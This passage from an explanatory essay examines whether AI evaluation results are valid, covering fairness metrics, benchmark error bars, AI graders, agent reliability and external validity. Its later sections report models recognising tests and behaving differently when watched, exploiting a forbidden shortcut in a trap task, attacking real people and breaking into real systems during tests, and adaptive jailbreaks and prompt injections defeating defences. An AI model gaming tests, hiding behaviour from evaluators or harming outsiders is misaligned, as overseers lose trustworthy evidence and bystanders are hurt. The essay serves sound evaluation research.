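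One metric under "explainable and interpretable" is decision set cardinality, the number of rules in a decision set. A decision set is a list of if-then rules, such as "if the message mentions chest pain and the patient is over 50, mark it urgent". A nurse can read five rules faster than 500, but NIST defines these properties by what people can learn about how a system reached its output, and this metric only counts rules. A program with the single rule "mark every message routine" gets the best possible score. Ten short rules may also be easier to follow than three rules with 15 conditions each.

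The clinic could test whether the number of rules measures explainability by giving nurses lists of different lengths. The nurses would see new messages and predict how the system would rank each one and what change would alter the ranking. The lists should be equally accurate and have equally complicated rules, so that only the number of rules varies. If nurses predicted better with fewer rules, that would be some criterion evidence for the metric. If they did equally well with five rules and 15, cutting a list from 15 to five would improve the score without improving the nurses' understanding. A positive result would apply only to nurses and decision sets. The metric can't be applied to a neural network, which has no list of rules to count.

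The catalogue entry has a definition, a reference and links to software, but no results from such an experiment. Another entry is better because it involves people. It compares how accurately they do a task with and without the system's explanations, which is closer to what the experiment would measure. But their accuracy might also rise because a confident explanation persuades them to copy a system that is usually right.

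Some entries also need more detail before their scores can be interpreted. The catalogue lists "compliance rate", the percentage of prompts a model complies with, under safety. A high rate is good if the prompts are harmless and bad if they ask for help with a crime.

### Fairness definitions that conflict

People can still dispute whether a model is fair when every measurement of it is exact. Suppose a court uses a model to flag defendants who are likely to be arrested again. The model scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, and the police later rearrest 50% of group A and 20% of group B. In both groups, 80% of the people the model flags are rearrested (a precision of 0.8), and the model flags 80% of those who are rearrested (a detection rate of 0.8).

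| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Rearrested and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| All flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 100 | 40 |
| All not rearrested | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

Someone in group A who would not have been rearrested is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. This follows from the arithmetic, whatever kind of model the court uses. If *b* is the share of a group that is rearrested (its base rate), then:

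false-positive rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × *b* ÷ (1 − *b*)

If a model has the same precision and detection rate in two groups, its false-positive rates can match only if the groups have the same base rate or the model never flags anyone wrongly. The court could raise group B's false-positive rate to 20% by flagging another 120 people who will not be rearrested. But only half of the flags in group B would then be correct, compared with 80% in group A.

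A real example is the dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool used in US courts. Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides were using different ideas of fairness, and that choosing between them is a value judgment that the mathematics tends to obscure.

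They also object to the outcome COMPAS uses, new arrests, which include false arrests and leave out crimes that never lead to an arrest. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the base rates in the table partly measure policing, and so does every rate calculated from them.

A third definition requires a model to flag equal shares of both groups. This model fails that one too, because it flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other. DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, uses a similar rule. Models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, race and education, and the score gets worse as the gap between groups grows. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher scores on knowledge tests tended to rank worse on DecodingTrust-Fair, and that this correlation was stronger than the benchmark's correlation with other bias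 tests. They suggest that a model which knows more about real inequality may predict larger gaps.

A developer can document all of these rates, but combining them into a single fairness score would require a rule, and choosing that rule would implicitly settle the ethical question. More data or a better instrument would not remove the conflict, so the lack of consensus that NIST reported is unlikely to be temporary in the case of fairness.

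### Whether it is enough for a test to predict

A practical developer may object that a clinic doesn't need a theory of urgency if scores on 1,000 old messages predict how many emergencies the model will miss next month. Wallach and colleagues report hearing a version of this objection, that current tests are flawed but "kind of work". Jacobs and Wallach accept prediction as one kind of validity evidence, but they regard it more as evidence that a measure is useful than as evidence of what it means.

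The objection is sound for narrow uses such as the clinic's, but someone still has to show that the test predicts the outcome. There is little such evidence for safety scores. Wang and colleagues checked R-Judge scores against whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was +0.41 across 18 models but fell to +0.23 across 25. They also thought at first that models that did well on AgentHarm did badly on R-Judge, because the correlation was −0.64 across seven models, but it was +0.02 across 18. Many claims about what a benchmark predicts rest on samples no larger than these.

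Choosing which outcome a score should predict still requires deciding what the score is meant to measure. The care-cost models were built to predict costs, and a developer who checked them only against later costs would have had no reason to worry. To see the fault, someone had to know that the programme was meant to address need for care. For catastrophic misuse, there are too few cases to test predictions against, so the case for a test has to rest mainly on whether its content covers the danger.

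Other researchers doubt that trustworthiness can be a single quantity. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concludes that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by whoever has the power to define it. Researchers use the word both for a property of the system and for how users perceive the system. A charming chatbot that invents facts might score well on user perception but badly on the system property. Wallach and colleagues add that evidence that a measure is valid in one setting doesn't automatically carry over to another.

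Having many parts is not a fatal problem in itself. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition that need not rise and fall together. It works because doctors apply it to one kind of patient for a known purpose. A general trustworthiness score has no such purpose to determine how much each part should count. In the results of Wang and colleagues, for instance, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku scored as follows, with balanced accuracy (the average success rate on safe and unsafe records) used for R-Judge:

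| | R-Judge | Resisting planted instructions | AgentHarm | Equal weights | AgentHarm counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

DeepSeek-V3 ranks higher when the benchmarks have equal weight, and Claude 3 Haiku ranks higher when AgentHarm counts twice. The right weighting depends on how the model will be used. A company whose agent takes requests from anonymous strangers has good reason to give AgentHarm more weight, while one that wants a model to review other agents' records should give R-Judge the most weight.

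A combined score can therefore be defensible for a stated use if its documentation gives the weights and the reasons for them. Often a developer doesn't need one. The clinic can require that its model rank no more than 2% of urgent messages as routine in any age group, and test whether the model meets that limit, without first defining trustworthiness.

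## Whether the same test gives the same answer twice

Suppose the clinic now rents a language model from another company to sort its messages. To check the 2% limit, an employee runs the model on 1,000 urgent messages on Monday, and it ranks 18 as routine, which is within the limit. A colleague repeats the test on Thursday and counts 24, which is over it. At least six things could explain the difference.

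| What may have changed | Example | What the clinic can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's random choices | The model picks its words partly at random, so the same message can get a different rank | Run each message several times |
| The wording of the prompt | The colleague asked "Is this urgent?" instead of "Rank this message" | Average over several wordings |
| The test items | The colleague used another 1,000 messages | Use more messages and report an interval |
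| The software around the model | A time limit cut off some answers | Record the settings and keep them fixed |
| The grader | A different AI model decided which answers counted as misses | Check graders against people |
| The hosted model | The company updated it on Wednesday | Keep a reference test and rerun it |

### Accuracy on these questions and on questions like them

NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two quantities that people usually report as "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is how often a model correctly answers the questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how often it would do so across the wider population of similar questions.

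Benchmark accuracy is the right measure for a test whose questions are all public, such as the driving theory test in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). The clinic needs generalised accuracy, because next week's messages will not be the ones in its test.

The basic estimate is the same for both: average the scores on each question, then average over the questions. The intervals differ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and Wang both split the variance of the scores into two parts. Let *B* be the variance between questions, which exists because some are harder than others. Let *W* be the average variance within a question, which exists because the model may get the same question right one time and wrong the next. With *n* questions and *K* answers to each, the standard errors are:

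benchmark accuracy: √(*W* ÷ (*n* × *K*))

generalised accuracy: √((*B* + *W* ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*)

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions. Suppose a model answers each once and gets 80% right. For right-or-wrong scores, *B* + *W* is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error of generalised accuracy is therefore √(0.16 ÷ 198), or 2.8 percentage points, and the interval is 5.6 points either way, from 74.4% to 85.6%. If *B* were 0.10 and *W* were 0.06, more answers per question would narrow the intervals as follows.

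| Answers per question | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.4 points | ±5.6 points |
| 8 | ±1.2 points | ±4.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.4 points |

Rerunning a benchmark soon stops making the estimate of generalised accuracy more precise, and after that only adding questions helps. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this limit on a code benchmark. Differences between questions accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model, so even unlimited reruns could remove only the remaining 5% to 41%.

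Many testers divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*. NIST's *New Report*, an overview of AI 800-3, explains that this gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models may therefore differ significantly on these 198 questions without differing significantly on questions of this kind in general. The formulas also fail at extreme scores. If a model makes no mistakes, they give an interval of zero width, and the rule of three is a better guide.

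The usual standard error calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a mathematics test, are 250 problems, each given in ten languages. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error on real results rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

### What a generalised linear mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues also used a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a technique that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, it describes the probability *p* of a correct answer like this:

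log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

A model with an ability of 1.4 would have an 80% chance on a question of difficulty 0, but only a 35% chance on one of difficulty 2. The GLMM is "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities, such as a model's ability, with random ones. The question difficulties are random, drawn from a bell curve that represents difficulty across the wider population of questions.

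The researchers tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). On GPQA-Diamond, the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) gave estimates of generalised accuracy close to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. These intervals depend on extra assumptions and may be wrong if the assumptions are wrong. NIST points out that a GLMM also provides some ways to check these assumptions.

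The GLMM can also show features of the benchmark that an average hides. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so either the questions that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people, or the labels are poor.

Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks show why the split between *B* and *W* matters. One consists of word problems about tables of penguins, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. A set of models averaged about 83% on both. The models were more consistent on repeated penguin questions than on repeated logic questions, but their success varied more from one penguin question to another. A tester would gain more from adding questions to the penguin task and from repeating questions in the logic task.

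### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose one model scores 80% and another scores 85% on the same 198 questions. If we treat the two results as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.8 points. The second model's 5-point lead then has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points, so this test isn't enough to tell which model is better.

Pairing means comparing the models question by question. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better, and only the disagreements matter. If each model answers once:

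standard error of the lead = √((share of questions on which they disagree − lead²) ÷ *n*)

The table assumes that the rival gets 168 questions right and the original model 158, which is a lead of 5.1 points.

| Only the rival is right | Only the original is right | 95% interval for the rival's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (unpaired) | Unknown (unpaired) | −2.4 to +12.5 points |
| 30 | 20 | −1.9 to +12.0 points |
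| 21 | 11 | −0.5 to +10.6 points |
| 15 | 5 | +0.7 to +9.4 points |

With pairing, the five-point lead is significant only in the last row. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about the same as the standard error for one model alone. On GPQA-Diamond, that would mean about 32 disagreements, as in the third row, so a typical five-point lead would narrowly miss significance.

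Pairing works better when each model also answers every question several times. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculated the smallest lead that would count as significant for models with about 50% accuracy. It was 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over many answers. A buyer who has only two published totals can't pair or average the answers, so developers have a good reason to record the result for each question.

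*evalci* (2026) presents a software library for such intervals and describes every routine in it as decades old. For this source of error, the problem is that testers don't use good methods that already exist, which is a weaker claim than premise 3.

### Wording, software and updates

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of eight common benchmarks without changing the correct answers, by adding typos and stray characters, inserting irrelevant context and rephrasing sentences. A single kind of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. On six multiple-choice tests, the worst word-level change, such as typos, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, while the worst rephrasing lowered it by only 0.4. The figures for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were 9.3 and 5.7. Wording accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's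 results, which is an upper bound because each version was run only once and some of the variation may have been random.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a much smaller effect on the knowledge test MMLU, where accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the instructions. The two results are compatible because Messing reworded clean instructions, while the largest drops in *Brittlebench* came from typos and stray characters. A fifth version did not ask for a letter as the answer, and many answers ran on until a length limit cut them off. Messing excluded this version as a different test. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of the error due to wording from about 3% to 70%, so a tester has to decide which prompts count as equivalent before measuring sensitivity to wording.

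An agent's score also depends on the computer it runs on. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six settings for memory and processing power. Its success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Under strict limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of faults such as the system stopping a program that briefly used too much memory. Generous limits also let an agent begin by installing large software packages, so the settings partly determine which strategies succeed. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0.

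Results also differ between reruns with the same settings. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a programming benchmark. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from run to run. Some variation remained even at temperature zero, which makes the model always choose its most likely next word.

Differences between reruns can be as large as the gap a buyer cares about, even when they account for a small share of the total variance. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), reruns explained only about 1% of the variance in results. Most of the variance came from differences between tasks and between systems, which can be far larger than the few points that separate leading models.

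Terminal-Bench 2.0 published confidence intervals that reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks, and these separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. Messing recalculated the intervals to allow for the choice of tasks and of harness (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), and the new intervals separate none of the pairs. OpenAI's intervals in the GPT-5 system card also come from repeated attempts at the same problems, and OpenAI warns that they may be too narrow.

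A customer sees only a hosted model's answers, so an unannounced update can look like random variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses paired questions and a "null test", which compares two samples from the same model. The clinic could run its reference messages twice on one day to measure how much the model's answers vary, then rerun them every month. If the monthly answers differed by clearly more than that, the clinic would know that something had changed, but not whether it was the model or the software around it.

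### AI models as graders

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer, but someone has to judge whether a paragraph of advice is harmful, and testers often give that job to another AI model. They usually check such a grader by how often it agrees with people. Raw agreement is misleading when nearly all answers fall into one class, so researchers correct for chance. A common statistic for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

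κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose people judge 60 of 1,000 answers unsafe. A grader that calls every answer safe agrees with them 94% of the time, but that is also the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0. Another grader flags 60 answers as unsafe, including 30 that people judged unsafe. It also agrees with them 94% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is only 88.7%, so κ is 0.47.

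Caban surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of agents and found that 26 report no chance-corrected statistic. In measurements by Gurram that Caban also cites, two people agreed with each other at κ = 0.835. A single AI grader reached 0.567 against human judgement, a panel of three AI models reached 0.432, and a program that searched for expected phrases reached 0.049. Human judgement isn't always a reliable standard, though. In another study Caban cites, three psychiatrists rating chatbot answers on mental health agreed less than chance would predict.

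Messing measured how much the choice of grader matters for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which funded the work. Three AI graders rated 141 answers from four language models. Differences between graders, including in how they reacted to particular answers and prompts, accounted for 73% of the uncertainty in the overall rating. In this test and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that allowed for such differences.

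Rating more answers doesn't solve this problem, because the same grader still rates all of them. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, Messing compared the ratings of one grader, using one prompt, with the average over three graders and five prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, the single grader's nominal 95% intervals contained that average only 78% of the time. This was worse than with 100 comparisons, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

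Averaging across graders and prompts also raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. But in Gurram's data the single grader did better than the panel, so a panel of graders still needs to be checked against people.

Caban argues that errors multiply across the stages of an agent test. Let *V*₁ be how well the tasks represent the intended ability, *V*₂ how closely simulated users resemble real ones, and *V*₃ how well the grader agrees with an independent standard, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

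overall validity ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

With values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the formula gives at most 0.42. There is evidence of problems at each stage. In one study Caban cites, for example, changing the AI model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. But Caban calls the formula a heuristic, and it assumes that the errors are independent. Caban doesn't calculate the result for any real benchmark, because no suitable value of *V*₃ exists for the five test configurations examined.

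The formula covers the stages of a test, but the length of a task adds a separate difficulty. If a grader must check 50 steps and has a 99% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others, it has only about a 60% chance of judging all 50 correctly.

### Agents that succeed only sometimes

Variation between runs makes an AI system harder to test, and it also affects the people who use it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of how dependably an agent behaves.

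| Property | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency (four measures) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost the same |
| Robustness (three) | Accuracy when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the request, each as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability (three) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a Brier score that combines the two |
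| Safety (two) | How often the agent keeps within set rules, and how serious its violations are |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Suppose one agent always succeeds at the same 60 of 100 tasks and always fails at the rest, while another has a 60% chance of success at every task. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.04. The first agent's owner can learn which tasks not to give it. However, the measure overstates the consistency of erratic agents when there are few runs. With five runs per task, as in the study, the second agent's expected score would rise to about 0.23.

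Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers reworded each task five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time and asked the agents how confident they were. They averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score, but left out safety because an average could hide rare but catastrophic behaviour.

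Accuracy rose much more than this score, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Recent models' confidence matched their average success rate more closely than older models' did, but on GAIA it was no more useful for distinguishing successes from failures. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The most common safety violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

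Rabanser and colleagues argue that pursuing accuracy alone is not enough. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but say that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They also concede that consistency is undesirable in some uses, such as brainstorming. Their evidence covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and an AI model judged the safety violations.

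In March 2026 the group commented on NIST's draft guide to automated benchmark tests, drawing on an earlier version of the study that covered 14 models. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and to recommend that testers report how results vary on each task and publish records of what agents did. These requests are reasonable for agents that act without human review, because an unpredictable failure takes effect at once.

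A test can give the same answer every time and still measure the wrong thing. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech, which would produce precise but incomplete results. Caban describes a grading rule that looks for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France and would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks. Such an agent would pass the same tasks on every run, so its outcome consistency would be a perfect 1.

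## Whether test results hold in use

Suppose the clinic corrects these faults. Its 1,000 urgent test messages represent urgency well, and the model ranks 12 of them as routine each time the test is run, which is within the 2% limit. The clinic still needs external validity, meaning that test results also hold in real use.

The simplest threat is that the test has a different mix of cases:

failure rate in use = sum over all kinds of case of (share of that kind in use × failure rate for that kind)

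Suppose the model misses 1% of urgent messages in fluent English and 5% of those in poor English. If 5% of the urgent test messages are in poor English, the overall miss rate is 1.2%. At a branch where 30% of urgent messages are in poor English, it is 2.2%, which is over the limit. The clinic can correct for this if it knows the share of each kind of message at the branch and has tested enough of each. Only 5 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed cover well-documented machine learning problems such as this kind of shift.

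Reweighting the test results doesn't help if the failure rate for the same kind of case is different outside the test. This can happen because people handle the answers badly, because the test questions were in the model's training data, because the model behaves differently when it detects a test, or because someone is trying to make it fail.

### What people do with the answers

A medical benchmark usually gives the model a complete description of a case. A patient at home may mention a headache but not a stiff neck, and the model may then give advice that fits the symptoms mentioned but is wrong for the patient. Even if the advice is right, the patient may ignore it.

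A randomised study by Bean et al. (2026), separate from the 2025 review of benchmarks, measured this effect. A later revision of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the study. The 1,298 participants, all members of the public, had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms in ten medical scenarios and decide what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and a control group did not.

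The models did well when they received the scenarios directly. But people who used the models chose the right kind of care no more often than the control group, and were worse at identifying relevant conditions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), apparently describing the same experiment, reports that performance at assessing conditions fell by more than half when lay people consulted the model about the scenario. Participants often left out necessary information and had trouble using the model's suggestions.

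The participants were acting out written scenarios, so the study doesn't show how people behave when they are ill themselves. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it less well. The study does show that the model's score alone was a poor predictor of its users' results.

Even people with medical training can benefit from a model and still get less out of it than its benchmark score suggests. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials with doctors. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a second, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial found that AI help improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but again the combination was not clearly better than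 the AI alone.

In another of these trials, clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate when researchers gave them systematically biased AI recommendations, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. This matters for any system with a human fallback. A nurse who checks the clinic's queue may look less carefully at a message because the model has marked it routine. The clinic then can't multiply the model's miss rate by the nurse's normal miss rate to estimate how often both will miss an urgent message, because their errors are no longer independent.

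The best remedy is to test the people and the model together, with a control group that works as before. The clinic could sort messages with the model on randomly chosen days and compare how long urgent patients wait. Such trials are slow, and a new version of the model may come out before the results do. Developers can also build models that ask users for missing context, as *Towards Better Health Conversations* recommends. A benchmark that gives the model complete descriptions would not detect this improvement.

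### Tests that leak or become targets

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers reach the model, either in its training data or during the test. In the clinic's first test, the model found 45 of 50 urgent messages, or 90%. Suppose 20 of those 50 were in the vendor's training data, and the model found all 20 because it had memorised them. That means it found 25 of the 30 that were new to it, or 83%, which is the better estimate for next week.

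Models that can search the web may find a test's answers while they take it. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that BrowseComp answers leak through academic papers, blog posts and pages on the software site GitHub, which can appear in a model's search results. Encryption can keep answers out of ordinary search results, but in some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted them.

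A benchmark can also lose its value even if its questions never leak. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If customers choose models by their score on a set of mathematics problems, a developer has reason to train on thousands of similar problems. The model's score then rises more than its general mathematical skill.

Blind test sets reduce both problems. An independent tester collects new questions, keeps them from the developer, runs the model and publishes only the scores. The questions can't enter the training data before the test, and the developer can't tune the model to them. If a model gets 90% on a public benchmark and 80% on blind questions of the same kind and difficulty, the gap suggests contamination or tuning. NIST runs a blind testing programme. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference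 with more than 100 participants, asks testers to secure and maintain their materials to make them harder for developers to game.

If the questions are secret, however, outsiders can't check whether they cover the right concept, so the tester gives up some evidence of construct validity to protect against leaks. One compromise is to publish questions after retiring them. When a model is hosted, the questions pass through its developer's servers the first time anyone uses them. The tester then needs either a contract that forbids the developer to keep them or a supply of new questions. The clinic has such a supply, since its patients write thousands of messages a week that no vendor has seen.

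### Models that recognise a test

A blind test keeps the questions secret, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. The scenario may be too neat, or the company files in it may contain nothing except the one document that would tempt an agent to misbehave. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results are evidence only of how it behaves under observation.

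The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models before their release, published results in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' awareness of tests rose from almost none to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

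To see why a figure like 96% weakens the inference from test to use, let *q* be the share of runs that a model treats as a test. Let *r*₁ be its failure rate in those runs and *r*₂ its failure rate in the others. Then:

observed failure rate = *q* × *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₂

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested (*r*₁) and 10% of the time when it does not (*r*₂). If it treats 96% of test runs as tests, the measured failure rate is about 1.4%. If it treats only 10% of real tasks as tests, the failure rate in use is 9.1%. A larger test would only estimate the 1.4% more precisely. The tester could separately examine the runs in which the model did not suspect a test, but 1,000 runs would include only 40 of these, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

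If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are equal, however, recognition makes no difference. The 96% is weak evidence about *q*, since a model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is. Whether behaviour changes matters more, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, made when the agents met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in use, whereas a model hiding bad behaviour would be expected to behave better in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

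Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling them the test's correct aim shifted results substantially in one direction, and telling them a false aim shifted results substantially in the other. An agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence may, for example, push past a warning it would otherwise respect. Unlike the comparison with real use, this experiment doesn't depend on OpenAI's judgement of which real decisions resemble the test. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its products behave better in use.

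*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that found a change in the more worrying direction. The test was a programming task with an obvious forbidden shortcut as bait. Peralice added one line to the prompt to state that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut, original prompt | Took the shortcut, with the added line |
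|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The added line hints at the test's aim as well as its existence, so this result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. The author calls the work very tentative, and the table covers only one task. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task not designed as a trap, so a low rate of cheating on obvious traps may be a poor guide to its honesty in everyday work.

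For its system card, the document it publishes about a model and its tests, Anthropic had another AI model score records of Mythos 5.2's behaviour from 1 to 10, based partly on readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the records reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema rightly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. A reader learns something about *q* but can't calculate the difference between *r*₁ and *r*₂.

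Bad behaviour in a test remains important evidence even if the model recognises that it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

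A model can also wrongly believe it is in a test because someone misinformed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the real systems of other organisations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model's belief that it is in a test is therefore a weak defence for harmful actions, since those actions can do real damage if the belief is wrong.

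More realistic tests help, but testers can't be sure that a more capable model won't notice a sign of testing that they missed. It is better to estimate how much such signs change the model's behaviour, by running the same tasks with and without them and by comparing test results with records of real use. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between test results and real use. The clinic can do something easier and let the model rank live messages for a month while nurses continue to sort them by hand. The model can't distinguish that month from normal use, because its inputs are exactly the same. Testers can't do this for some of the most dangerous behaviour, such as building a weapon, because nobody can arrange a real opportunity for it.

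### Opponents who adapt

Security tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Suppose the clinic collects 500 phrases that might trick the model into moving a message to the top of the queue, and 10 of them work. The success rate is 2%, but a patient's chance of jumping the queue may be different, because the patient will not choose a phrase at random from the clinic's list.

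Let *s*(*a*) be the probability that attack *a* succeeds. Apart from sampling error:

average of *s*(*a*) over the tested attacks ≤ highest *s*(*a*) among the tested attacks ≤ highest *s*(*a*) among all possible attacks

The usual success rate is an average over the attacks tested, so it can understate the worst case. A test can show that the worst case is at least as bad as its result, but it can't rule out a worse one. Running more attacks of the same kind makes the average more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the worst case. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success.

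Attackers who know about a defence can also adapt their attacks to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Many researchers had measured their defences against fixed collections of attacks that other people had written before the defences existed. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence had success rates above 90% in most cases.

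Those earlier results could have been accurate and repeatable for the attacks in the collections, but they failed as evidence of protection because the next attacker can try something else. Premise 3 is therefore strong for security against determined opponents, since the most common kind of measurement doesn't support the conclusion buyers want to draw.

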